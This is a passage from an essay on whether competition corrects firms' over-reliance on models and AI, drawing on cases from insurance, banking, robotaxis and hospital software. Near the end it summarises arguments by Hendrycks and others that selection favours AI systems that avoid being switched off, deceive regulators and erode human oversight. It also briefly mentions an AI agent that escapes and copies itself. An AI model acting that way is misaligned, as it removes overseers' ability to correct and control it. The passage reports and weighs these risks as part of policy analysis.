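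The catastrophe models had left out this legal cost, so insurers that used different models were exposed to it together. Even if the models judged the storm itself correctly, an insurer could meet the 1-in-130-year test and still fail after a much milder hurricane, so passing the test could give false comfort. Florida's insurance regulator had warned in early 2018, using data from before Irma, that abuse of these legal rules was driving up costs, but the legislature didn't make its main reforms until December 2022.

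When Hurricane Ian struck in September 2022, the first loss estimates from four modeling companies ranged from $28 billion to $74 billion. Milliman attributes most of the difference to uncertainty about lawsuits. An insurer that trusted only the lowest estimate would have planned for less than half the losses in the highest one.

Competition also changed which insurers were at risk. After Andrew, many national insurers avoided Florida or set up separate subsidiaries there, so that a disaster couldn't drain the parent company's capital. Smaller local insurers took their place. *When Insurers Exit* (Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2024) found that the new insurers covered the riskiest areas, held less capital and spread their risks less widely than the traditional ones, and that 20 percent of them became insolvent. They still had good ratings for financial stability. Here the stronger firms left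 and the weaker ones grew, partly because limited liability means the owners of a poorly capitalized insurer don't have to cover losses beyond the company's capital.

A repeat of Andrew would test these arrangements much harder than Irma did. According to Insurance Journal, the major modeling companies estimate that the same storm on the same track would now cost insurers about $70 billion to $100 billion. If it came ashore 50 miles farther north and hit Miami directly, the cost would exceed $200 billion.

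### Failures that leave nobody to learn from them

Insurers could learn from Hurricane Andrew because most of them stayed in business, and regulators and researchers were still there to study what had gone wrong. After a larger disaster, fewer people are left to draw the lesson and fewer firms are left to apply it. If a failure would destroy everyone who could learn from it, anyone who looks back over the record will find no such failure, whether its yearly chance was 4 percent or one in a million.

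People can still learn from near misses and imagined disasters. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, by a working party of Oxford researchers and insurance specialists, recommends that firms study near misses, keep a variety of models and test scenarios that don't come from any model. But firms would have to act on what they learned before they lost any money, and the insurers who received AIR's figures before 1992 mostly failed to do that.

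Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a careless company's bankruptcy would be little consolation if the company also caused civilization to collapse. They give the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data.

They answer that such a concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the accident itself, so policy should aim for decentralization and resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. They recommend early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and stronger defenses for whatever AI might damage. They also favor competition between AI developers, public release of some models and several regulators instead of one. In their view, keeping powerful AI in a few hands would create single points of failure, because a weakness in one model would affect every product built on it. They compare this with the worms that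 spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Decentralization limits the damage if a failure stays with the firm that caused it. If 100 firms each control 1 percent of the world's devices, one firm's accident affects 1 percent of them. But if an accident at any firm could spread to everyone, more firms means more chances of one. If each firm has a 0.1 percent chance of such an accident each year, the chance of at least one is about 1 percent a year with 10 firms and 9.5 percent with 100.

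Narayanan and Kapoor also mention this possibility, using the example of an AI agent that escapes from a little-known company and copies itself. They consider such catastrophes speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, and they would rely on the same defenses, such as better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure. They acknowledge that some of their proposals, including the release of open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. Market selection can't supply the defenses in time, because a firm bears the whole cost of its defenses while others get most of the benefit.

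## Whether surviving firms learn

Most of the insurers that survived Hurricane Andrew started using better models, largely because rating agencies and regulators pressed them to. Competition might put similar pressure on firms, because a manager who could lose customers to a rival has more reason to check decisions than one with no rivals. If so, competition could correct over-reliance on models without closing any firms. There is good evidence for this among car dealers, but much less among banks.

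### Car dealers and their bonus contracts

*Competition and Anomalies Redux* (Huffman, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,170 American dealerships that sold one large manufacturer's vehicles from 2017 to 2019. The manufacturer ran a scheme that paid dealers a bonus on every vehicle if their sales for the month were high enough relative to the same month a year earlier. Each year, dealers who joined chose between a contract that cost $40,000 and paid larger bonuses and one that cost $20,000 and paid smaller ones. About 60 percent of the dealers joined at least once, and the contracts paid them nearly $300,000 a year on average.

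To choose well, a dealer needed a rough forecast of the coming year's sales. In 2018 and 2019, the large contract had double the bonuses and double the fee of the small one. A dealer who would earn $50,000 in bonuses under the small contract would keep $30,000 after the $20,000 fee. Under the large contract, the same sales would earn $100,000 and leave $60,000. So any dealer who expected to profit from the small contract should have picked the large one, unless they cared more about limiting their possible loss to $20,000 than about the extra profit.

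Huffman and colleagues counted each dealer once for every year it was in the scheme and found that 20 percent chose wrongly, at an average cost of $18,453 a year. About 12 percent should have taken the large contract, 7 percent should have stayed out of the scheme, and fewer than 1 percent should have taken the small contract. The most common mistake was therefore too little confidence in future sales.

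These figures are based on what each dealer went on to sell, so they count some reasonable forecasts that turned out badly as mistakes. But bad luck can't explain many of the costly mistakes. Some dealers gave up $50,000 to $60,000 by taking the small contract. That choice made sense for the typical dealer in this group only if they expected sales to drop by more than 27 percent, which fewer than 5 percent of dealers experienced in any year.

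Huffman and colleagues then compared the mistakes with local competition, measured by the other dealers' share of the area's sales and how concentrated those sales were. Their model predicts a mistake rate of 16 percent under perfect competition and 34 percent under monopoly. Dealers also made fewer mistakes when competition in their own area increased. But even in the most competitive quarter of the data, 17 percent of choices were wrong, and those mistakes cost about as much as mistakes elsewhere.

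### How competition reduced the dealers' mistakes

Over the three years, 461 of the dealerships (about 11 percent) left the market. The effect of competition stayed almost the same when Huffman and colleagues left these dealerships out, though it should have shrunk if competition worked by closing the careless ones. In one version of the test, going from no competitor with any market share to one competitor with all of it raised the mistake rate by 17.6 percentage points among all dealers and by 18.4 among the survivors. Dealers in competitive areas were also not significantly more likely to close. Huffman and colleagues conclude that competition mainly made surviving dealers choose better, and they cite similar research on ready-mixed concrete.

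An average mistake of $18,453 is too small to ruin most dealerships, and three years is little time for closures to change how common the mistake is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 dealers make the mistake, and 16 percent of them close within three years, compared with 8 percent of the others. That leaves 904 dealers, 168 of whom make the mistake, so the mistake rate falls only from 20 percent to 18.6 percent, even though the mistake doubled the chance of closing. Closures might reduce the rate more over several decades.

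Leaving out the closed dealerships probably also overstates how much a typical dealer improves, as Huffman and colleagues acknowledge, because the dealers who closed may have been the least able to respond to competition.

It is unclear how far the result applies to firms that rely on models. The dealers faced a simple choice every year and could easily check it afterwards by working out what that year's sales would have earned under each contract. A bank, however, can't check its forecast of losses in a housing crash until a crash happens. The main estimates also combine overconfident mistakes with the more common overly cautious ones, so they don't show how well competition corrects overconfidence alone.

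### Banks that did badly in both 1998 and 2008

Banks had a chance to learn from a crisis in 1998, when Russia's default caused the market turmoil that ruined LTCM. In March 2008, Lehman Brothers' chief executive, Richard Fuld, said, "We learned a ton in '98." Lehman went bankrupt six months later. At Goldman Sachs, one executive who remembered 1998 got approval in 2004 for the bank to borrow for longer periods, so that it would depend less on lenders who could quickly withdraw.

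Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, tested which response was more typical. They studied 347 American banks, including investment banks, that were publicly traded in both 1998 and 2006. They measured how far each bank's shares fell from August 1998 to their lowest point that year, and how they performed from July 2007 to December 2008. If banks had learned from their 1998 losses, those that lost the most should have done better the second time.

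Banks whose shares fell further in 1998 did worse in the later crisis. For every extra percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost another 0.66 points a year in the later crisis. A bank whose shares fell 40 percent in 1998 would typically have done about 13 points a year worse in that crisis than one whose shares fell 20 percent. Banks that did badly in 1998 were also more likely to fail. About 7.5 percent of the banks in the sample failed by the end of 2009, and a fall in 1998 that was 12.5 points deeper than average raised the chance of failure by about 5 points.

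The pattern came mostly from the fifth of banks that did worst in 1998, and it appeared only among the larger half of the banks in the sample. Banks that still had the same chief executive in 2006 were no different from the rest, so the pattern seems to depend more on the bank than on its chief executive. Share prices in calmer years didn't predict the losses of 2007 and 2008, and losses in 1998 didn't predict how the shares did in 2005 and 2006.

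Fahlenbrach and colleagues also looked at 51 banks that were in the worst-performing third in both crises. In the three years before each crisis, these banks had grown much faster than the others, borrowed more, and relied less on customers' deposits, which are less likely to be withdrawn suddenly.

| Share of what the bank owed | Bad in both crises, 1997 | Other banks, 1997 | Bad in both crises, 2006 | Other banks, 2006 |
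|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term borrowing | 27% | 9% | 18% | 8.5% |
| Customers' deposits | 59% | 84% | 65% | 79% |

The 51 banks seem to have learned something, since they had less short-term debt in 2006 than in 1997. But they still had twice as much as other banks. Short-term debt and fast growth explained only part of the link between the two crises, so the 51 banks must have differed from other banks in other lasting ways.

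These results have two other possible explanations. Fast growth on borrowed money may have earned enough in good years to make up for the losses in bad ones, in which case the banks understood the risk and chose to take it. Or the banks may have learned to buy safer investments, which then did unexpectedly badly. Something like this happened at UBS, which switched from commercial mortgages to securities it thought it could sell quickly. Fahlenbrach and colleagues say they can't rule out the second explanation, because there is no good way to measure how risky the banks' investments looked at the time.

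### JPMorgan's new risk model in 2012

JPMorgan came out of 2008 stronger than its rivals, and the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* describes the bank's reputation for good risk management. Four years later, JPMorgan's chief investment office, which invested deposits the bank hadn't lent out, lost about $6 billion. The office held a large portfolio of contracts whose value depended on how likely companies were to default on their debts.

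In January 2012, the portfolio's value at risk (VaR) exceeded the unit's limit and pushed the whole bank over its own. According to a 2013 Senate report on the losses, the bank temporarily raised the limit while the unit sought approval for a new VaR model. When the new model took effect at the end of the month, the unit's reported VaR fell from about $132 million to $66 million. In the first three months of the year, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

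Part of the drop came from a spreadsheet mistake (Treasury & Risk, *Spreadsheet Snags*, 2013). According to the bank's own report, published in January 2013, the spreadsheet should have divided the change in a default rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 1.0 to 1.2 percent, the correct figure was 0.2/1.1, or 18 percent, but the spreadsheet produced 0.2/2.2, or 9 percent. The portfolio therefore appeared about half as volatile as it was. The bank couldn't say exactly how much this lowered the VaR, because the mistake may not have affected every contract.

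The group that approved the model knew that staff were copying data into it by hand. It also accepted very limited back-testing (comparing the model's forecasts with actual results) because the unit said it lacked the data for more.

JPMorgan had other warnings besides VaR. According to the Senate report, the unit exceeded one of its risk limits or warning levels more than 330 times from January to April. Managers often responded by questioning the measure or raising the limit. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the unit's judgment in early 2012 as poor and said that scrutiny hadn't kept up as the portfolio became more complex.

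This was only partly a case of trusting a model too much, because the unit wanted a bigger portfolio and adopted a model that happened to allow it. Zillow's purchasing managers allegedly did something similar when they added to the prices their algorithm produced. To catch the problem, either firm would have had to be unusually suspicious of a number that suited it.

JPMorgan's good judgment about mortgage securities in 2006 hadn't spread to every part of the bank. A $6 billion loss was nowhere near enough to threaten the bank, which made a record profit of about $21 billion in 2012. It stopped using the new model that May and later reorganized the unit, but regulators were also demanding changes. JPMorgan told investors that many of the steps regulators ordered in January 2013 matched those its own reviews had recommended, so it's hard to know which it would have taken on its own.

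### Why managers see too few failures

Firms can also learn from other firms' mistakes instead of making their own. Alchian noted that managers often look for what successful firms have in common and copy it. Jerker Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, explains why this imitation can mislead them. Failed firms disappear, so managers mostly see the survivors. A risky practice produces some very good results and some very bad ones, and the firms with the very bad results are the most likely to have failed.

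Suppose 100 firms rely heavily on a model and 100 are cautious. The cautious firms all earn 5 percent. Of the heavy users, 60 earn 12 percent, while the other 40 lose 15 percent and close. The table compares the two practices based on which firms an observer knows about.

| Firms the observer knows about | Average return, heavy users | Average return, cautious firms |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.2% | 5% |
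| Survivors and half of the failures | 5.3% | 5% |
| Survivors only | 12% | 5% |

Cautious firms do much better on average, but anyone who looks only at firms still in business will think that a firm can more than double its profit by relying on its model. Even someone who knows about half of the failures will see almost no difference between cautious firms and those that rely on their models. A management book or consultant's survey based on today's leading firms will have the same problem. The faster competition removes failed firms, the more misleading the surviving firms become as evidence, so competition can make a dangerous practice look better to the firms that remain.

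The effect may be weaker for spectacular failures. Managers across the financial industry heard about LTCM and Knight Capital, and stories like these may even make a risk seem more common than it is. The effect is probably strongest for small firms that close quietly, or for a bad product line that a large firm drops without explanation. Official investigations help because they preserve evidence about firms that no longer exist. For example, when a bank failure costs the American deposit insurance fund a large amount, the law requires an inspector general to report on why the bank failed.

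Research can suffer from the same bias. Because Fahlenbrach and colleagues needed share prices from both crises, their sample leaves out every bank that disappeared between 1998 and 2006. Banks that failed in those years had probably learned the least from 1998, so the study may understate how often banks repeated their mistakes.

A firm's own history can be misleading too, because it covers only what the firm did. A shop that has always charged $10 has no sales figures to show how many customers would come at $8. In the theory in *How to Pick a Model if You Must* (Whitmeyer, 2026), a firm keeps whichever of its models best fits the results of its own choices, even if all its models are wrong.

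### What American bank regulators asked for in 2011

Rules can spread a lesson to firms that haven't yet suffered a loss. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk that bankers usually call SR 11-7. In 2017, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it for the banks it supervises. The guidance covered models that banks used for many purposes, including stress tests and checks on whether staff kept to internal limits (FDIC, 2024).

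The guidance treated both errors in a model and misuse of a sound model as risks, much like the distinction between model error and misplaced trust. A bank was supposed to keep a list of its models and have people who hadn't built them check each one before use. The checkers would examine the model's theory and data, then keep monitoring it and comparing its forecasts with what happened. The same applied to models bought from suppliers. If a model had known weaknesses, the bank could limit its use or add a margin to its results.

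The main principle was "effective challenge", the Federal Reserve's term for criticism from informed and objective people who could get a model changed. It depended on incentives, competence and influence, and JPMorgan's investment office seems to have lacked all three. According to CFO's summary of the bank's findings, some of the unit's risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge its practices. The unit's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the portfolio.

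The guidance was nine months old when JPMorgan approved its new VaR model. The bank had a review group, as the guidance recommended, and it reviewed the model. Knight Capital had also complied only superficially with a new rule shortly before its own loss. An examiner can easily confirm that a review took place, but it's much harder to tell whether the reviewers had the power to reject the model.

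### Whether the rules make models better

There is little direct evidence on whether the 2011 guidance made banks' models more accurate. It applied to all the large banks at about the same time, so there was no similar group of exempt banks to compare them with. The closest evidence is Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with more powerful risk managers had fewer bad loans in the crisis, though their data predate the guidance.

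There is better evidence on the capital rules that rely on banks' own models. Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that the banks least able to afford extra capital understated their risk the most. After a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its reported VaR more often in the next quarter.

Under the capital rules from before 2008, a bank could reduce its required capital by understating its risk. Suppose its true one-day VaR is $20 million, which means it needs about $190 million in capital. If it reports $12 million instead, its losses will exceed the reported VaR on about 20 days a year, and the penalty will raise the multiplier in the rules from three to its maximum of four. The bank will still need only about $152 million, a saving of $38 million, though regulators could make it replace the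 model.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found a similar problem with bank loans in Germany. When banks there started using their own models to set capital for loans, the models underestimated how many borrowers would default. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew the loans were riskier than the models estimated. Large banks, which were more likely to use the new approach, gained business at the expense of smaller ones, so competition rewarded the banks with less accurate figures.

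Under the capital rules, a bank saved money by reporting less risk. SR 11-7 offered no such direct reward, so banks had less reason to game it, although they could still comply only on paper. A firm that deliberately reports too low a risk figure isn't, strictly speaking, over-relying on a model, because it knows the figure is wrong. But its investors and regulators may believe the figure, and over time so may managers who joined after the firm chose it.

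### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version keeps the advice to test and monitor models and assign clear responsibility for them. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance isn't enforceable and that examiners won't criticize a bank for not following it. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

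The agencies also narrowed what counts as a model. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. JPMorgan's VaR model would probably still count, because its spreadsheets carried out a statistical method. The program that crippled Knight Capital would not, because it only split up and sent out orders.

There are reasonable arguments for a lighter approach. Small banks complained about the cost of validating simple models, and the OCC had already told community banks that they didn't have to validate models every year. If validation had become mere form-filling, cutting it back could free staff to examine the models that matter most. But banks that check less will have lower costs and report higher profits until one of their models fails, and examiners will no longer be pressing them to do more.

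The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, such as language models that write text, or AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. The agencies explain that both are new and changing quickly, and they plan to ask banks and the public for information about how banks use them.

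## When competition punishes heavy reliance on AI and when it rewards it

Most industries outside banking never had guidance of this kind, so profit and loss is the main check on firms that hand work to AI systems. How well that check works depends on who bears the losses when the AI goes wrong.

### What the firm saves and what others lose

A firm gains by delegating a task to AI if the saving exceeds the expected loss the firm bears, but society gains only if the saving exceeds the total expected loss, including the part that falls on others.

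Suppose delegation saves a firm $2 million a year but adds a 2 percent yearly chance of an accident that does $300 million in harm, of which the firm would pay $50 million. The firm's expected loss from accidents is $1 million a year, so it gains $1 million a year on average. The total expected harm is $6 million a year, so society loses $4 million a year.

The firm's managers may know the 2 percent figure exactly and still delegate, because delegating makes money for their shareholders. If a rival refuses to delegate, its costs will be $2 million higher, and it may lose customers to cheaper firms. Economists call this a race to the bottom, and it can happen even if nobody in the industry misjudges the technology.

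| Firm's share of the $300 million | Firm's average yearly result | Society's average yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | +$1 million | −$4 million |
| $100 million | $0 | −$4 million |
| $200 million | −$2 million | −$4 million |
| $300 million | −$4 million | −$4 million |

Competition favors delegation as long as the firm expects to pay less than $100 million per accident. A firm might expect to pay so little because limited liability protects its owners, or because victims can't prove what harmed them. If courts made the firm pay the full $300 million but victims could trace only one accident in six to the AI, the firm would again expect to pay $50 million per accident.

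The 2 percent should include only the extra risk compared with having people do the work. If the AI makes fewer serious mistakes than the staff it replaces, delegation can benefit both the firm and everyone else.

### Why self-driving cars differ from social media

Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can end a race to the bottom, as it did in meatpacking and mining. Their main modern example is self-driving cars, where they compare four companies.

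Alphabet's Waymo introduced its cars cautiously, volunteered information about their safety and had the best safety record. General Motors' Cruise expanded faster and had a worse record. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax. In March 2018, one of its test cars, with a backup driver in the seat, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Critics often accused Tesla of testing unfinished software on its customers.

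When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025, Uber had sold its self-driving unit, GM was closing Cruise, and Waymo led the market. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was too early to tell how its approach would affect the company. They believe that safety helped cause these outcomes, but four companies are too few to prove it. Waymo also had the longest experience and a very rich parent company.

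TikTok's success pushed rival social media companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees. Critics blame these algorithms for many social harms, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that neither market forces nor regulators have done enough about them.

Part of their explanation is that a car crash is much easier to trace. A crash has a time, a place and usually a video, and the company's reputation suffers at once. If a teenager becomes depressed after years of using several apps, nobody can say with confidence how much any one algorithm contributed, and researchers still disagree about the average effect. Transportation also has more than a century of safety standards, although people did not hold carmakers responsible for safety in the early decades.

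Regulators also have more power over self-driving cars than over social media. They can revoke a self-driving car company's permission to operate, but no American agency licenses recommendation algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media.

### What ended Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Its detection system didn't register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

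The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to federal safety regulators without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise's written report also omitted the dragging. Cruise gave the regulators the full video that day but never corrected the report. It later admitted the offense and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

On October 24, California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists grounds including that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's leaders left, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

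Competition did play a part. WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that GM cited "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market" and the time and money it would need to expand. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million. Two years earlier, Ford had closed its own self-driving venture, Argo AI, without being forced to by a suspension, because it saw no path to profit for years. GM might eventually have given up on Cruise even without the crash.

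But customers did little to drive Cruise out. The injured woman was a pedestrian, and passengers who liked the service had no direct reason to leave. The fine equaled about four hours of Cruise's average losses. The suspension cost far more, because it stopped Cruise's driverless service in California while Waymo kept expanding there. So the regulator seems to have turned a safety failure into a competitive disadvantage. GM then decided how long to keep funding Cruise, much as Zillow's managers did with Zillow Offers.

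Cruise might well have kept growing after the crash if there had been no regulator. Waymo's presence also mattered, because with no rival to overtake it, GM might have waited for the suspension to end. GM kept much of what it had bought. It moved Cruise's engineers to driver-assistance systems for personal cars, and in June 2026 its chief product officer said that this work would eventually lead back to robotaxis (Popa, 2026, *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*).

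### Waymo and Tesla in 2026

Waymo has since had its own problems with regulators. It began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, then paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 after its cars had entered construction zones. It made changes and gradually brought the rides back from late July, but the changes didn't work well enough. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9.

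Three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame on November 5. The next day in San Francisco, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11, calling the driverless cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, and Waymo again stopped freeway rides everywhere. It then recalled all 4,488 of its cars for driving into closed lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police officers signaled by hand. By the end of the month, Waymo had fixed only one of the two faults.

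Waymo said the freeway incidents involved no collisions or injuries. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo's software keeps changing, so its past record may be a poor guide to the current system's safety.

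A system's accuracy depends on how it is used, so it can be much safer than people on ordinary streets and still be unreliable around closed lanes. Waymo relied too much on its software when it returned to the freeways before the software could handle them. The state stepped in before any accident had hurt the company, so competition had nothing yet to punish. Waymo still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

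Tesla's record is harder to judge. In July 2026, its head of AI said that its driverless taxis had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Waymo's record covers about 700 times as many miles. Even if Tesla's taxis had had no incidents of any kind, their true rate could have been as high as one every 127,000 miles, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Tesla later launched a service with its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, and the cars had eight crashes in the first two months (Loynds 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*).

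Tracing harm is also less reliable than the comparison with social media suggests. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes an investigation that identified three more deadly crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was reportedly on. Parts of the federal records were blacked out, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what happened. If customers can't compare two companies' safety, the more careful company gains little from its caution.

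### The sepsis tool whose errors hospitals couldn't see

Hospitals had even more trouble judging the sepsis tool that Epic released in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the tool. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* cites their main results. The tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

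A common score for such tools is the chance that they rank a random patient with the condition as riskier than a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5. The sepsis tool scored 0.63 in the Michigan test, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own earlier studies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three independent studies and found a score of 0.65.

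A hospital could easily overlook the failures of Epic's sepsis tool. When the tool failed to flag a patient, staff saw a very sick person and not a software error. To count the missed cases, the hospital would have had to review the records of patients who never triggered an alert. Staff did notice false alerts but learned to ignore many of them. Patients rarely know which software a hospital uses, and a hospital is unlikely to replace its whole record system because of one weak feature. Epic therefore had little to fear from a competitor with a better sepsis tool.

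In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that addressed several of the researchers' criticisms and could adjust to each hospital's data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It beat the old version at all four and scored between 0.82 and 0.92. But when it was set to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

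For every 1,000 patients in the study at the Michigan hospital, the new tool would have caught about 25 of 41 sepsis cases and flagged about 165 people who didn't have sepsis. The test left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the hospital had a blood count. They made up 30 percent of Michigan's cases, so the tool caught 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, or about 42 percent of all cases.

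The alarm threshold hospitals would need also varied, from a score of 14 out of 100 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to test the tool on its own patients, which many hadn't done with earlier tools.

By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's new version. More than 100 organizations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan test and three years after Epic had released a better product. Competition played little visible part in the improvement, which came after academic researchers found the problem and Epic revised its product.

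### The argument that competition rewards giving up control

Several AI researchers expect competition to push firms toward too much reliance on AI rather than away from it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ from one another, and firms differ in how much work and freedom they give them.
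2. Developers and firms copy the systems and practices that succeed.
3. Firms that rely more on AI work faster and more cheaply, so their rivals have to follow or lose business.
4. The systems that spread most widely tend to be good at acting on their own, replacing workers and avoiding being switched off.
5. People gradually lose control of the systems, though nobody planned it.

Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish", meaning that their behavior helps them spread at people's expense, even if they have no bad intentions. He compares them to a business that can steal trade secrets or deceive regulators without getting caught, which gives it an edge over one that refuses to cheat on principle. That edge depends on nobody tracing the harm, as the private-cost condition would predict. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, adds that firms face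 strong pressure to reduce human oversight.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems will become selfish. They start from the idea that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI can do most of the work, companies and governments need people less.

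Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to eventually make faster and better business decisions than people, so a company that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind competitors that give up control. AI also scales more easily, because a company can copy a program but has to train each new employee. Employment rules and payroll taxes apply to people but not to software. When firms expect to automate a job, they stop training people to do it, which makes automation harder to reverse.

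In this story, firms can cause harm without trusting their AI systems too much. Each firm may judge its systems correctly and profit from using them. The harm comes from the firms' combined effect on people who depend on wages and political influence, so the firms don't suffer a loss that would correct them.

### Checking that is worth more to society than to the firm

A calculation shows where these predictions differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's. Suppose an AI system makes one million decisions a year for a firm. A person can check each decision for $3 and will catch 90 percent of the errors. Each uncaught error costs the firm $100 and other people $900.

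| AI error rate | Cost of checking everything | What checking saves the firm | What checking saves everyone | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 million | $4.5 million | $45 million | Firms keep checking |
| 1% | $3 million | $0.9 million | $9 million | Firms stop, though others lose more than the firms save |
| 0.2% | $3 million | $0.18 million | $1.8 million | Firms stop, and the check wasn't worth its cost |

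Checking is profitable for a firm only if the error rate is above about 3.3 percent, but it is worthwhile for society down to about 0.33 percent. Between those rates, competition leads firms to drop checks that people outside the firm would want to keep. As AI improves, more firms' error rates will fall into that range, and some will fall below it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction fits industries where AI errors are still common or where the firm pays for most of them. Hendrycks's prediction fits industries where AI is reliable enough that oversight looks wasteful, and where the remaining errors harm others. As AI improves, firms can therefore have less incentive to check it while checks are still useful.

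### Replies to the pessimists

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that arms races between companies differ from sector to sector, and that regulators can deal with them within each sector. If the firm in the example had to pay the full $1,000 for each error, it would keep checking when the error rate was 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that they hadn't seen firms rapidly adopt AI for tasks with serious consequences, even where no rule prevented it. By 2026, they had conceded that they'd been too confident about AI companies' basic precautions.

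Kulveit and colleagues doubt that regulation would be enough, because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence both public opinion and the rules. A California regulator did stop a wealthy company, Waymo, after incidents that hurt nobody. But Waymo operates on public roads under a permit, and few AI systems do.

Another objection, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. Scandals, strikes, shortages of money or new laws could slow the process or give people time to respond. Uninterrupted progress is possible, but these scenarios need an argument for it.

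The pessimists' case is also weaker in the short run because businesses close slowly. If over-reliant firms can last for decades, so can cautious firms with slightly higher costs. Competition could work faster if the cost difference is large, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, or if managers copy rivals before any firm closes. Imitation is probably the greater danger, because managers can see that a rival has cut its staff long before they can see any harm from the cuts.

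### Firms that changed course in 2025 and 2026

Firms do reverse AI projects when the resulting problems hurt them quickly. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive said its focus on cost had lowered service quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again, though it kept the assistant. That August, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had introduced an automated voice system, dropped a plan to cut 45 call-center jobs. The staff's union said calls had been increasing and the bank was asking team leaders to answer phones.

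*'You just hired a million bad employees'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Ford brought back experienced engineers, nicknamed "graybeards", to work alongside its AI systems. It also describes companies whose AI agents ran up huge bills. One executive privately estimated that monthly spending had risen from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July. The article attributes a $500 million loss in a single month to Amazon, but that figure is second-hand and deserves caution.

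Much of the article comes from an essay by George Sivulka, whose company Hebbia sells AI to large firms. Sivulka thinks the agents fail because employees can't describe tasks clearly enough, so the agents call themselves repeatedly to correct their work. He has a commercial reason to blame management rather than the technology. Whatever the cause, the firm using the agents gets the bill, usually within weeks, so this kind of over-reliance is about as easy to correct as any.

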